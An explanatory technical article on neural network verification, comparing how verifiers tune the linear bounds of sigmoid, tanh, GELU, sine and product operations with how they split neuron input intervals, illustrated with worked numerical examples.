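# Tuning the linear bounds of sigmoid and tanh neurons versus splitting their intervals in neural network verification

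## Bounding a network with straight lines

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Many of the most successful verifiers bound each nonlinear function in the network with two straight lines, one above it and one below. Straight lines are easy to combine across layers, so the verifier can compute a guaranteed limit on the network's output. But the lines are loose where the function curves, and the errors can add up until the verifier fails to prove a property that is true.

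When a proof fails on a network with smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, a verifier can move the lines, which is called tuning, or cut one neuron's input range in two and draw new lines on each part, which is called splitting. Both take computing time, and their effects partly overlap. Sigmoid and tanh are used in the gates of LSTMs, a family of recurrent networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list sigmoid in benchmark networks for power systems, database indexes and the detection of distribution shift.

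### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set C of allowed inputs, and a number h(x) computed from the output f(x). The task is to prove that h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

Image robustness is the usual test case. Take a classifier that assigns scores f₁(x), f₂(x), … to the possible classes, and an image x₀ that it correctly puts in class c. The allowed inputs are all images in which each pixel differs from its value in x₀ by at most a small number ε. Mathematicians call this set the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, though it is really a box. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, define the output quantity as the worst margin over the other classes,

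h(x) = min over i ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_i(x)).

If h stays positive on the whole box, no permitted change to the pixels can alter the predicted class. A verifier often handles each rival class i separately and builds the subtraction f_c − f_i into the weights of the last layer. Each instance in the annual competition consists of one network, one handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, one ε and a time limit.

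Finding the exact minimum of h is hard. For networks with ReLU activations (the function max(0, z)), the problem is NP-complete, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons. Verifiers therefore compute a certified bound, a number that is provably no greater than the true minimum of h. If the bound exceeds zero, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be too low.

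### From the output back to the input

Layer k of a feed-forward network first computes the weighted sums z_k = W_k v_{k−1} + b_k, where v_{k−1} contains the previous layer's outputs and v₀ is the input x. It then applies the activation function σ to each sum separately, so v_k = σ(z_k). The difficulty in bounding the network comes entirely from σ, because the weighted sums are already linear.

To enclose σ between two lines, the verifier has to know where on the curve a neuron can be. That is the neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u], a range that provably contains its weighted sum z for every allowed input. On this interval the verifier picks a lower and an upper bounding line,

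s_L z + t_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ s_U z + t_U for all z in [l, u].

The lines need not be valid anywhere else, and a narrow interval therefore permits a much tighter pair than a wide one.

Backward bound propagation then works from the output towards the input. Suppose the verifier already has a bound of the form h(x) ≥ A_k v_k + c, in which the row A_k holds one coefficient for each neuron of layer k. (At the last hidden layer these coefficients are just the output weights.) It now has to get rid of v_k = σ(z_k). The sign of each coefficient decides which line to use. Where the coefficient is positive, a smaller σ(z) makes the sum smaller, so a safe lower bound needs the lower line. A negative coefficient reverses the inequality and calls for the upper line. With A_k⁺ for the positive entries of A_k and A_k⁻ for the negative ones, the substitution is

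A_k v_k + c ≥ (A_k⁺ S_L + A_k⁻ S_U) z_k + A_k⁺ t_L + A_k⁻ t_U + c,

where the diagonal matrices S_L and S_U hold the slopes of the layer's lines and the vectors t_L and t_U hold the intercepts. Next the verifier replaces z_k by W_k v_{k−1} + b_k, which is exact. This gives a bound in terms of the previous layer, with new coefficients

A_{k−1} = (A_k⁺ S_L + A_k⁻ S_U) W_k

and a constant that has absorbed the intercepts and biases. The same two steps repeat until only the input is left: h(x) ≥ A₀x + c.

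What remains is to find the worst x in the box. Each pixel can move by ε in either direction, and the damaging direction is the one opposite to the sign of its coefficient, which costs ε times the coefficient's absolute value. Adding up these costs gives the certified bound:

h(x) ≥ A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A₀.

The pre-activation intervals come from the same procedure. For the first layer they are exact, since z₁ is a linear function of the input. For a neuron further in, the verifier treats the neuron's weighted sum as the network's output and propagates back from there, once for the lower end of the interval and once for the upper. It has to do this layer by layer, because each pass needs the lines of all earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues put the total at on the order of m²n³ steps for m layers of n neurons. This is quick on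 modern hardware. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) report about half a second on one processor core for a sigmoid network with four layers and 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Loose lines in early layers also widen the intervals of later neurons, which forces looser lines there too.

### The lines that CROWN draws

The procedure so far works with any valid pair of lines. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a fixed rule to choose them.

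Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped, bending upwards (convex) to the left of zero and downwards (concave) to the right. They are steepest at zero, the inflection point, where sigmoid has slope 1/4 and tanh has slope 1, and nearly flat far from it. The choice of bounding lines depends on where the pre-activation interval lies relative to the inflection point.

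| Position of [l, u] | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Right of zero (l ≥ 0) | Tangent at a point inside the interval | Chord between the two endpoints of the curve |
| Left of zero (u ≤ 0) | Chord between the two endpoints | Tangent at a point inside the interval |
| Across zero (l < 0 < u) | Line through the left endpoint that touches the curve on the right side | Line through the right endpoint that touches the curve on the left side |

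The bounds in the first two rows follow from the curvature. A concave curve lies below its tangents and above its chords, and a convex curve does the reverse. The tangent can touch the curve at any point in the interval, and Zhong and colleagues describe a version that uses the midpoint. In the third row, the curve changes from convex to concave, and the upper line must stay above both parts. CROWN draws this line from the left endpoint and uses binary search to find where it is tangent to the concave part. If that point lies beyond u, CROWN uses the chord instead. The lower line is the mirror image, drawn from the right endpoint.

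With these lines, Zhang and colleagues certified MNIST networks of three layers and 1,024 neurons per layer in under two seconds per image. The average certified radius ε was 0.021 for the sigmoid network and 0.012 for the tanh network, but the networks have different weights, so the radii can't be used to rank the two functions. On harder problems, the lines leave many images undecided. Shi and colleagues ran CROWN on a six-layer sigmoid network with 100 neurons per layer at ε = 0.015 and proved robustness for 53 of the first 100 test images. Attacks found counterexamples for only 7 of the others, which left 40 undecided.

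A very small network shows how this happens. Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, so that x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, and let there be two tanh neurons with weighted sums z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 1. The output quantity is

h(x) = tanh(z₂) − tanh(z₁) − 0.15.

The true minimum of h(x) is about 0.052, at x = 1, so the property holds. The second neuron has the interval [0, 2] and a positive coefficient, so the verifier needs its lower line, the chord 0.482 z₂. The first neuron has the interval [−1, 1] and a negative coefficient, so the verifier needs its upper line, which in CROWN is 0.816 z₁ + 0.055 and touches the curve at z₁ ≈ 0.458. Substituting both lines gives h(x) ≥ −0.334x + 0.277. The minimum of this bound over the box is 0.277 − 0.334 = −0.057, so the proof fails. The whole gap between this value and the true minimum comes from the first neuron's line, which is 0.109 above the curve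 at z₁ = 1.

### Two remedies

Tuning looks for better lines without splitting any intervals. In the example, CROWN chooses the upper line with the least area between itself and the curve. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that lines which are optimal for each neuron alone may not give the tightest bound on the output. Here the error that weakens the bound occurs at x = 1, so a line that is close to the curve there is more useful, even if it is poor elsewhere. Any tangent point between 0.458 and 1 gives a valid upper line on this interval. Moving it to about 0.907 yields 0.482 z₁ + 0.283, which has roughly five times as much area between line and curve but raises the certified bound from −0.057 to about 0.05. This proves the property, and the bound is now very close to the true minimum. A real network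 has thousands of such tangent points, too many to place by hand, so the verifier treats the certified bound as a function of all of them and adjusts them together by gradient steps.

Splitting keeps the same recipe but shrinks the intervals. Cutting the first neuron's interval at zero gives the verifier two subproblems, one with z₁ in [−1, 0] and one with z₁ in [0, 1]. The property holds if the verifier can prove it for both. With CROWN's recipe, the left part has a certified bound of 0.332, which is enough to prove the property there. The right part reaches only −0.041, because the tangent at its midpoint is still too high at z₁ = 1. Cutting that part again at 0.5 gives bounds of 0.093 and 0.030, which completes the proof. This example slightly overstates the benefit of splitting. Since z₁ is the input, each cut also shrinks the set of inputs, whereas for a neuron deep in a network the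 verifier must keep the cut as an extra constraint.

Branch and bound is the systematic form of splitting. The verifier first tries to prove the property without splitting, and if that fails it keeps a pool of open subproblems. It takes one out, chooses a neuron and a point at which to cut its interval, and computes a certified bound for each of the two parts. Parts with a positive bound are finished, and the others go back into the pool. The search ends with a proof when the pool is empty, or without an answer when time runs out. Every cut replaces one subproblem with two, so the pool can grow exponentially, and the choice of neurons to cut matters a good deal. GPUs speed up the search by bounding many subproblems in parallel.

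The software library auto_LiRPA implements both tuned bounds, called α-CROWN, and split constraints, called β-CROWN for ReLU and GenBaB for general nonlinear functions. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on that library and won the 2026 competition, propagates tuned bounds inside a branch-and-bound search.

### Why smooth functions are different from ReLU

Much of this machinery was developed for ReLU, where tuning and splitting have fairly distinct roles. A ReLU neuron causes error only if zero lies strictly inside its input interval [l, u]. The upper line is then the chord, and the lower line is az for some slope a between 0 and 1. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, while a tuned verifier adjusts a by gradient steps. No choice of a makes both lines match ReLU across the whole interval, because the function has a kink at zero. Splitting the interval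 at zero removes the error, because the function is the constant 0 on the left part and z on the right, so it serves as its own upper and lower bound on each part. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes split neurons as becoming linear and losing their individual relaxation errors.

Splitting a ReLU network must therefore end. If n neurons have intervals that contain zero, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of left and right parts, and the network is linear within each one. The number of combinations may be too large to work through, but it is finite, so tools can guarantee completeness for ReLU networks. The team behind the verifier PyRAT describes completeness as always reaching a true or false result, given enough time, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*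 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

No split makes a smooth function like tanh exactly linear on each part. If tanh is split at zero, the left part is convex and the right part is concave, so each is bounded by a chord on one side and a tangent on the other, with a gap between them. Further splits narrow the gap, but every part that has any width is still curved. There is also no obvious place to split. Zero is the only sensible point for a ReLU, but for general functions Shi and colleagues had to let the verifier choose among many points.

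Splitting a ReLU neuron's interval at zero makes the neuron exactly linear on each side, which tuning can never do. For sigmoid and tanh, a split only reduces an error that better lines might also reduce, and it doubles the number of subproblems. In the small example above, one well-placed tangent point was as effective as two splits. It is not obvious whether and when tuning can replace splitting in networks of realistic size, because each bounding line must hold over the whole interval and the worst input may fall at a different point in each neuron's interval.

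## Which lines are valid, and the parameter that picks one

Every pre-activation interval has infinitely many valid upper lines. Most are too loose to be useful, because a valid upper line stays valid however far up it moves. To tune its lines by gradient steps, a verifier needs a way to describe the useful ones, ideally with one parameter per line that can change without making the line invalid.

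*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) works out such a description for sigmoid and tanh as part of FROWN, a method for tuning CROWN's lines. Each line has a slope and an intercept, and the intercept is easy to eliminate. It affects only the constant term in backward bound propagation, so with all slopes fixed, lowering an upper line or raising a lower line can never reduce the certified bound. Each slope therefore has one best intercept, at which the line just touches the curve.

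That still leaves every possible slope. Lyu and colleagues call one lower line tighter than another if it lies above the other everywhere inside the interval and still stays below the curve. For upper lines, the directions reverse. A valid line is tight if no other valid line is tighter. An interval can have many tight lines. For example, the tunable lower lines of a ReLU are all tight, because any two of them cross at zero and each is higher on one side.

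### Tight lines for an S-shaped function

The table below lists all the tight lines for sigmoid and tanh in each of the three interval positions that CROWN distinguishes. The point l_d is where a line from the curve's left endpoint is tangent to the right-hand side of the curve. Its mirror image, u_d, is where a line from the right endpoint is tangent to the left-hand side.

| Position of [l, u] | Tight upper lines | Tight lower lines |
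|---|---|---|
| Left of zero (u ≤ 0) | The chord only | Tangents at any point from l to u |
| Across zero (l < 0 < u) | Tangents at any point from l_d to u, or the chord only if l_d > u | Tangents at any point from l to u_d, or the chord only if u_d < l |
| Right of zero (l ≥ 0) | Tangents at any point from l to u | The chord only |

When the input interval lies to the right of zero, any tangent to the curve is a valid upper line. The best lower line is the chord joining the curve's endpoints, so there is nothing to tune. The chord is itself valid, and every other valid lower line lies on or below it because it cannot pass above either endpoint. To the left of zero, any tangent is a valid lower line and the chord is the best upper line.

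When the interval crosses zero, a tangent at some point d > 0 is a valid upper line if it is on or above the curve at l. The tangent already lies on or above the whole concave part of the curve, including the point at zero. On the convex part, between l and zero, the curve lies below the chord that joins its two ends, so a tangent that is on or above the curve at both ends is also above it in between. As d moves to the right, the tangent gets flatter and its height at l increases. The first valid tangent is therefore the one that meets the curve at l, and every tangent point from there up to u is valid too.

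For sigmoid, l_d is about 0.488 when l = −1, 0.917 when l = −2, 1.264 when l = −3, and still only 2.44 when l = −10. An interval that extends well past zero on both sides therefore leaves a wide range of tangent points for both the upper and lower lines, while a lopsided interval may allow tuning of only one of them. On [−3, 1], the first valid tangent point for the upper line is 1.264, outside the interval, so the only tight upper line is the chord, with slope 0.171. The lower line can touch the curve anywhere between −3 and −0.488.

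### Sigmoid on [−2, 2]

On the interval [−2, 2], the upper tangent points run from 0.917 to 2. The slope falls from 0.204 to 0.105 along the way. A tangent at 0.5 would be invalid, because its height at z = −2 is only 0.035, while the sigmoid is at 0.119. Three of the valid lines look like this:

| Tangent point | Slope | Intercept | Gap at z = −2 | Gap at z = 0 | Gap at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
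| 0.917 | 0.204 | 0.527 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| 1.4 | 0.159 | 0.580 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.671 | 0.342 | 0.171 | 0 |

None of these lines is best everywhere. Moving the tangent point to the right makes the line more accurate at the right end of the interval, but it loses rather more accuracy on the left than it gains.

The lower lines follow from the symmetry σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) of the sigmoid σ. Every upper line s z + t has a matching lower line s z + 1 − t with the same slope, and the lower tangent points run from −2 to −0.917. Because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, tanh on [−1, 1] is a rescaled copy of sigmoid on [−2, 2]. Its upper tangent points therefore run from 0.458 to 1, the range used in the small example with two tanh neurons.

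CROWN's fixed rule for intervals across zero takes the first valid tangent. On [−2, 2], this line has the least area between itself and the curve. A straight line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint, so the valid line with the least area is the one lowest there. The midpoint here is zero, where the table shows the smallest gap for the tangent at 0.917. The rule can do badly on lopsided intervals. On [−1, 5], the rule's line from the left endpoint reaches 1.68 at z = 5, although sigmoid never exceeds 1. The tangent at the midpoint, z = 2, reaches only 1.20 at z = 5 and encloses much less area.

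### The same idea for GELU and sine

Tangent points also work for functions that are not S-shaped, but someone has to redo the case analysis for each one. Shi and colleagues did this for two activation functions when they built GenBaB.

GELU is z Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip just left of zero. An interval entirely on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point, so the procedure for S-shaped functions still works there. If the interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord, which tuning cannot change. The lower line is a tangent, and the verifier uses binary search to find the two limits of the tangent point, where the line passes through the left or right endpoint of the curve. On [−3, 3], for instance, the tangent point can move between about −0.98 and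 0.98, so the slope can vary from −0.08 to 1.08, close to a ReLU's range of 0 to 1. The upper line is 0.5 z + 1.496, which is nearly 1.5 above the curve at zero.

Sine is harder because an interval can contain several peaks and troughs. The verifier first tries the chord and keeps it as a fixed line if it is valid. Otherwise, if the function is monotonic on the interval with at most one inflection point, the verifier uses the S-shaped procedure. In the remaining cases, the horizontal line at −1 is always a valid lower line and touches every trough. The lower line can also slope down to the right, touching the curve shortly before the first trough, up to the limit set by the tangent through the left endpoint. If it slopes up, it touches the curve shortly after the last trough, and the limit is the tangent through the right endpoint. Shi and colleagues join these two ranges at the horizontal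 line, so one parameter covers both.

On the interval [0, 4π], the lower line with the steepest downward slope starts at the origin and touches the curve at z ≈ 4.49, with a slope of −0.217. From there, the parameter increases the slope through 0 to 1, where the line touches the curve at the right endpoint. The upper line works the same way, with peaks in place of troughs.

### Choosing the slope and computing the intercept

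Kern and colleagues avoid most of this case analysis. In their method SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), the parameter is the slope m, and the intercept follows from it:

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of (σ(z) − m z).

By this definition, σ(z) ≤ m z + b(m) on the whole interval, so the upper line is valid for every slope m. The lower line uses the minimum instead of the maximum. A badly chosen slope therefore only makes the line loose, whereas a tangent point outside its permitted range can give an invalid line and hence a false proof.

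The work lies in finding the maximum. It occurs either at an endpoint of the interval or at a point where the derivative of σ equals m, since that is where σ(z) − m z stops rising. The derivative of sigmoid at z is y(1 − y), where y is the function's value. Setting this equal to m gives a quadratic equation with the solutions

y = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), and z = log(y / (1 − y)), for 0 < m ≤ 1/4.

For tanh the derivative is 1 − y², which leads to

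y = ±√(1 − m), and z = artanh(y), for 0 < m ≤ 1.

(The main text of the SLiR paper prints arctan in this formula, but its appendix has the correct function.) The verifier evaluates σ(z) − m z at l, at u, and at whichever of these two points lie inside the interval. The largest value is the upper line's intercept, and the smallest is the lower line's.

For sigmoid on [−2, 2] with m = 0.15, the two candidate points are z = ±1.491. The four values of σ(z) − 0.15z are 0.419 at −2, 0.407 at −1.491, 0.593 at 1.491 and 0.581 at 2. The largest gives the upper line, 0.15z + 0.593, and the smallest gives the lower line, 0.15z + 0.407. Both are tangents that also appear in FROWN's ranges. For S-shaped functions, the same tight lines can be specified by slope or by tangent point. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) presents α-sig, an earlier method for sigmoid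 alone that also computes the intercept explicitly from the slope.

If m increases by a small amount δ, the intercept b(m) changes by −δ times the touching point, so the line pivots on the point where it touches the curve. A gradient method can use this rate of change directly.

The same reasoning gives a quick test for lines from another source. An upper line with a given slope on an S-shaped function only needs checking at the left endpoint and at the point on the concave side where its gap to the curve is smallest. A lower line needs checking at the mirror images of these two points, so a pair of lines takes four checks. PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, uses a four-point test of this kind. It proves robustness cryptographically, without revealing the network's weights, and every operation inside such a proof takes a lot of computation. PANDA therefore searches for the lines outside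 the proof and checks only four inequalities per neuron inside it.

### When there is no formula for the touching point

For GELU and many newer activation functions, no simple formula gives the points where the derivative equals m. A verified numerical search could still find the maximum, but the verifier would have to repeat it for every neuron after every gradient step. Kern and colleagues found that this takes far too much computation. SLiR instead replaces the activation function once, before tuning starts, with two piecewise-linear functions, one above it and one below.

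SLiR first approximates the curve with straight segments, working from left to right and making each segment as long as it can while keeping the error within about 10⁻⁴. This step uses standard numerical routines that come with no guarantees, but the next step makes the result valid. For each segment, SLiR computes a safe upper limit on how far the curve rises above it, then shifts the segment up by that amount. The shifted segments form the upper surrogate. Their ends don't have to meet, because the surrogate only has to stay above the curve.

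To get the safe limit, SLiR uses the Piyavskii method, which needs a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function never changes by more than L times the distance moved. (For sigmoid, L = 1/4 works.) Between two sampled points, the function cannot rise above either of the two lines that climb from the samples towards each other with slope L, so the height at which they meet is a ceiling for that stretch. The method takes a new sample under the highest ceiling, replacing that ceiling with two lower ones, and repeats until the highest ceiling is within 10⁻⁴ of the function or 1,000 rounds have passed. It returns the highest ceiling, which is never below the function's maximum, so the limit is safe despite any remaining error.

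Kern and colleagues make two changes to the textbook version. They allow a different Lipschitz constant on each part of the curve, which helps with functions that are steep in one place and flat elsewhere. They also bound the activation function first and subtract the segment's slope, γ, afterwards. The usual approach treats the difference as a new function with the constant L + |γ|, which makes one of the two lines steeper than necessary.

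During tuning, the verifier finds b(m) by evaluating the difference between the surrogate and m z at one end of each segment and taking the largest value. The difference is linear on each segment, so its maximum is at one end, and the sign of the slope difference determines which. The computation needed to build the surrogate depends on the range of inputs in a layer and on the number of segments. It does not grow with the number of neurons in the layer, because they all share the surrogate.

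Kern and colleagues found that α-CROWN uses 1,340 lines of code to relax the one-variable activation functions that both tools support, while SLiR uses 154. A new function needs either a formula for its touching points or a Lipschitz constant. Hand-written rules can also give loose bounds on intervals that their developers did not anticipate. Kern and colleagues show an interval on which α-CROWN's starting lines for tanh enclose an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for SLiR's. SLiR takes longer to run because it has to search for its starting slopes and, where there is no formula, build the surrogates. After tuning, each method verified 33 of 100 images on a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons.

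### Keeping the slope within useful limits

Every slope gives a valid line, but a gradient method works poorly when it can choose any slope. When Kern and colleagues tuned raw slopes on an image classifier, the bounds got much worse after the first step. Many slopes give lines that are not tight, and a step of ordinary size easily lands on one.

On [−2, 2], for example, a slope of 0.22 is too steep for a tight upper line on sigmoid. The maximum of σ(z) − 0.22z is at the left endpoint, so the lowest valid line with that slope is 0.22z + 0.559. This line meets sigmoid at the left endpoint and lies above the tangent through the same point, which has slope 0.204, everywhere else on the interval. A slope below 0.105 is too shallow for a similar reason, with the line meeting sigmoid at the right endpoint instead.

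For a general function, the limits on an upper line's slope come from the upper convex hull of the graph, which has the shape of a string stretched over the curve from one endpoint to the other. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the string runs straight from the left endpoint to the tangent point at 0.917, with slope 0.204, and then follows the curve until its slope has dropped to 0.105. FROWN obtains the same two limits from its case analysis. Kern and colleagues prove that for any upper line whose slope is outside the hull's range of slopes, there is a tighter upper line whose slope is inside it. The lower hull limits the slopes of the lower lines in the same way.

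SLiR estimates the hull from sampled points on the curve. An error in the estimate can make a line looser but not invalid, because b(m) is computed afterwards. The intervals can shrink during tuning, so SLiR recalculates the hull for each neuron at every step.

The permitted range can be very narrow. On one interval, the upper lines for an activation function called LogLog have slopes between 0.0571 and 0.1248, and a step of 0.1 would jump right across this range. SLiR therefore tunes an unrestricted number θ and converts it to a slope:

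m = m_min + (m_max − m_min) / (1 + e^(−θ)).

For any θ, m stays between its limits, and the same step size suits neurons with very different ranges. A starting slope m corresponds to θ = log((m − m_min) / (m_max − m)). This is infinite at either limit, so SLiR keeps the starting point slightly inside. Near the limits, m changes very little with θ, so a line that starts there will hardly move at first. CROWN's line for an interval across zero is exactly at the upper limit.

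Lyu and colleagues found that a tighter line sometimes gives a looser bound on the output, so a verifier can lose precision by ignoring lines that aren't tight. This happens because a line is tighter only inside the interval [l, u], and backward propagation does not enforce that interval. It replaces z with an expression in terms of earlier layers. If the verifier uses different lines in those layers from the ones that produced l and u, the expression can go beyond the interval. For example, the horizontal line at 0.881 is a valid upper line for sigmoid on [−2, 2], and the tangent at z = 2 is tighter. But if the expression for z can reach 2.5, the tangent's height there is 0.933, so the horizontal line gives the tighter bound.

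Lyu and colleagues prove that tighter lines never worsen the bounds if the verifier uses the same lines in every pass. Tuning usually uses different lines in different passes, because each neuron's interval improves when it is computed with its own lines. FROWN nevertheless searches only among tight lines. Lyu and colleagues say this simplifies the implementation, and they expect a wider search to give even better bounds.

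### Products of two variables

LSTMs and transformers also multiply numbers that both depend on the input. An LSTM multiplies the output of a sigmoid gate by the contents of its memory. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies vectors called queries and keys to compute how strongly each word should draw on every other word, then multiplies a third set of vectors, the values, by the resulting weights. The verifier has to bound each product xy over a rectangle, with x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], so the two bounding lines become planes.

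*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) gave two lower planes and two upper planes for this purpose. One lower plane follows from (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, which is true everywhere on the rectangle. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The lower plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y differs from xy by exactly (x − l_x)(y − l_y), so it is exact along the left and bottom edges of the rectangle and its error is largest at the top right corner. The other lower plane comes from (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 and is exact along the right and top edges. Both have the same average error, and no valid lower plane has a smaller one. One upper plane is exact along the left and top edges, and the other is exact along the right and bottom edges.

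A verifier that uses fixed planes has to pick one of these, but Shi and colleagues blend them in GenBaB. Any weighted average of two planes below xy is also below xy, so the weight α, between 0 and 1, becomes the tunable parameter. The upper planes get their own weight. Every weight gives a valid plane, so no binary search is needed. The average error is also the same for every weight, so tuning only changes where on the rectangle the error falls.

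Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tested two parameterizations for the products in attention. The first is the same blend of planes, with a weight that runs from −1 to 1. For the second, they derived a convex quadratic function that stays below xy on the rectangle and has the smallest average error of all such functions. Its average error is a third less than the best plane's. Because the function is convex, every plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound, and the coordinates of the tangent point are the parameters. In both versions, a sigmoid conversion like SLiR's keeps the parameters within their limits.

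The tangent planes look more flexible, since each one has two parameters where a blend has one. A change of coordinates shows that they are not. Let p and q be x and y shifted and scaled so that each runs from −1 to 1. Everything in xy is then linear except for the term pq. The quadratic bound becomes pq ≥ (p + q)²/2 − 1, and the two families of lower planes are

- blended planes: pq ≥ α(p + q) − 1, with α between −1 and 1
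- tangent planes: pq ≥ w(p + q) − w²/2 − 1, where w is the sum of the tangent point's two coordinates.

Only the sum w matters, so the tangent planes also have one parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the blended plane with α = w has the same slopes and is higher by w²/2. For w above 1, the blended plane with α = 1 is at least as high everywhere on the rectangle, and for w below −1 the same holds for α = −1. So for every tangent plane, some blended plane is at least as good.

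The experiments support this. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one to three attention layers to classify the sentiment of reviews, and measured how far they could move one word's vector before the proof failed. Across the three model depths, two datasets and three ways of measuring distance, there were 18 settings. The blended planes gave the largest average distance in every setting, between 0.3% and 10% more than the fixed planes. The tangent planes did worse than the fixed ones in five settings. For the three-layer models, the tuned methods took up to 100 seconds per query, and the fixed planes up to 21.

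The blended family includes the fixed planes, at α = −1, so a perfect search would never do worse than the fixed planes. But on the one-layer model for one of the datasets, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, the fixed planes gave the largest radius on 22 of 50 test cases and the blended planes on 21. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to the optimization, which is non-convex and can miss the best parameters.

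## Tuning the lines for the output bound

Many verifiers place the tangent points so that the lines enclose the least area, because calculating these lines requires only the neuron's own interval. The lines that give the highest certified bound also depend on the rest of the network.

### Least area and best bound

Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2 and one sigmoid neuron whose weighted sum is x itself. The output quantity is

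h(x) = 0.15x − σ(x).

Sigmoid has a negative coefficient here, so the verifier needs an upper line s x + t. Substituting it gives h(x) ≥ (0.15 − s)x − t, and the minimum of this bound over the box is −2|0.15 − s| − t. Three of the valid tangents give these results:

| Tangent point | Slope | Area between line and curve | Lowest point of the linear bound | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 0.204 | 0.11 | x = 2 | −0.635 |
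| 1.491 | 0.150 | 0.37 | the same at every x | −0.593 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.68 | x = −2 | −0.761 |

The first line has the least area, but it is steeper than 0.15, so the linear bound falls towards x = 2, where the line is 0.055 above the curve. The tangent at 1.491 has a slope of exactly 0.15, so the terms in x cancel and the certified bound is −0.593, the true minimum of h. This tangent encloses more than three times as much area as the first line, yet it would prove h(x) + 0.6 > 0 and the first line would not.

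Area weights errors equally across the interval, but the certified bound depends only on the error at the worst input, where the linear bound is lowest. That input is unknown before propagation, so least area is a reasonable first guess. Kern and colleagues use it this way in SLiR, which first takes 100 gradient steps to find slopes that enclose little area and then tunes for the output bound.

### One gradient step

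α-CROWN's tuning loop comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, who developed it for the slopes of ReLU's lower lines. For tangent points, one round of the loop has four steps:

1. Propagate. The verifier computes the intervals and the certified bound with the current lines.
2. Differentiate. It computes how fast the certified bound would change if each tangent point moved.
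3. Step. It moves every tangent point in the direction that raises the bound, by an amount proportional to that rate of change.
4. Project. If a point has left its valid range, the verifier puts it back at the nearest end.

The software that computes gradients for training a network can also carry out the second step, without hand-written formulas, because bound propagation consists of matrix products and simple functions. One backward pass gives the derivative of the certified bound with respect to every tangent point.

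For a single neuron, the rate has a simple form. Let A be the coefficient of the neuron's output in the backward pass and d the tangent point of the line in use. Let z* be the value that the neuron's weighted sum takes when the worst input passes forward through the current lines. The neuron then contributes A(s z* + t) to the bound. If d moves slightly, the slope s changes at the rate σ″(d) and the intercept t at the rate −d σ″(d), where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. With the intervals held fixed, this gives

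rate of change of the bound = A σ″(d) (z* − d).

An upper line has a negative A and touches the concave side of the curve, where σ″ is also negative. For a lower line, both are positive. A σ″(d) is therefore positive in either case, and a gradient step moves every tangent point towards z*, where the line's error currently loosens the output bound.

In the one-neuron example, suppose the search starts from the least-area line and moves the tangent point by 4 times the rate at each step. The worst input is initially x = 2 and the rate is 0.095, so the tangent point moves from 0.917 to 1.296 and the certified bound rises from −0.635 to −0.604. The second step moves the tangent point to 1.567, which is past the best point, and the bound falls to −0.618. The line's slope is now below 0.15, so the worst input is now x = −2, far from the tangent point, and the rate is large and negative. The third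 step would move the tangent point to 0.23, where the tangent is not a valid upper line. Projection returns it to 0.917, and the search repeats the same three points indefinitely.

A smaller step size avoids this large cycle, and shrinking the steps over time makes the search settle at 1.491. Such kinks are common because the slope of the certified bound changes abruptly whenever the worst input jumps to another corner of the box. A verifier can also keep the best bound it has found, which here would be −0.604.

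In a deeper network, better lines in early layers also narrow the intervals of later neurons. Xu and colleagues therefore let the gradient pass through the intervals as well. They compared the result with linear programming, which can find the best output bound for given intervals but cannot change them. On a ReLU network, the bound was well below the linear programme's before tuning and above it after some gradient steps. A new linear programme using the tuned intervals gave only a slightly better bound.

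Because the intervals change, the verifier must recompute the valid range of each tangent point before it uses the lines. If an interval has widened, an old tangent may cross the curve.

### Separate lines for each target

In one run, a verifier computes one bound for each rival class, and a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the later hidden layers. Each bound has its own worst-case input, so the best lines differ from one bound to the next.

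Suppose the one-neuron network has a second output, 0.11x − σ(x). The best upper line for this output has a slope of 0.11 and touches the curve at 1.938. It gives a certified bound of −0.661, which again equals the true minimum. Using the same line for the first output would loosen that output's bound from −0.593 to −0.741. The two outputs can use different lines because both lines are valid on the same interval and each bound is proved separately.

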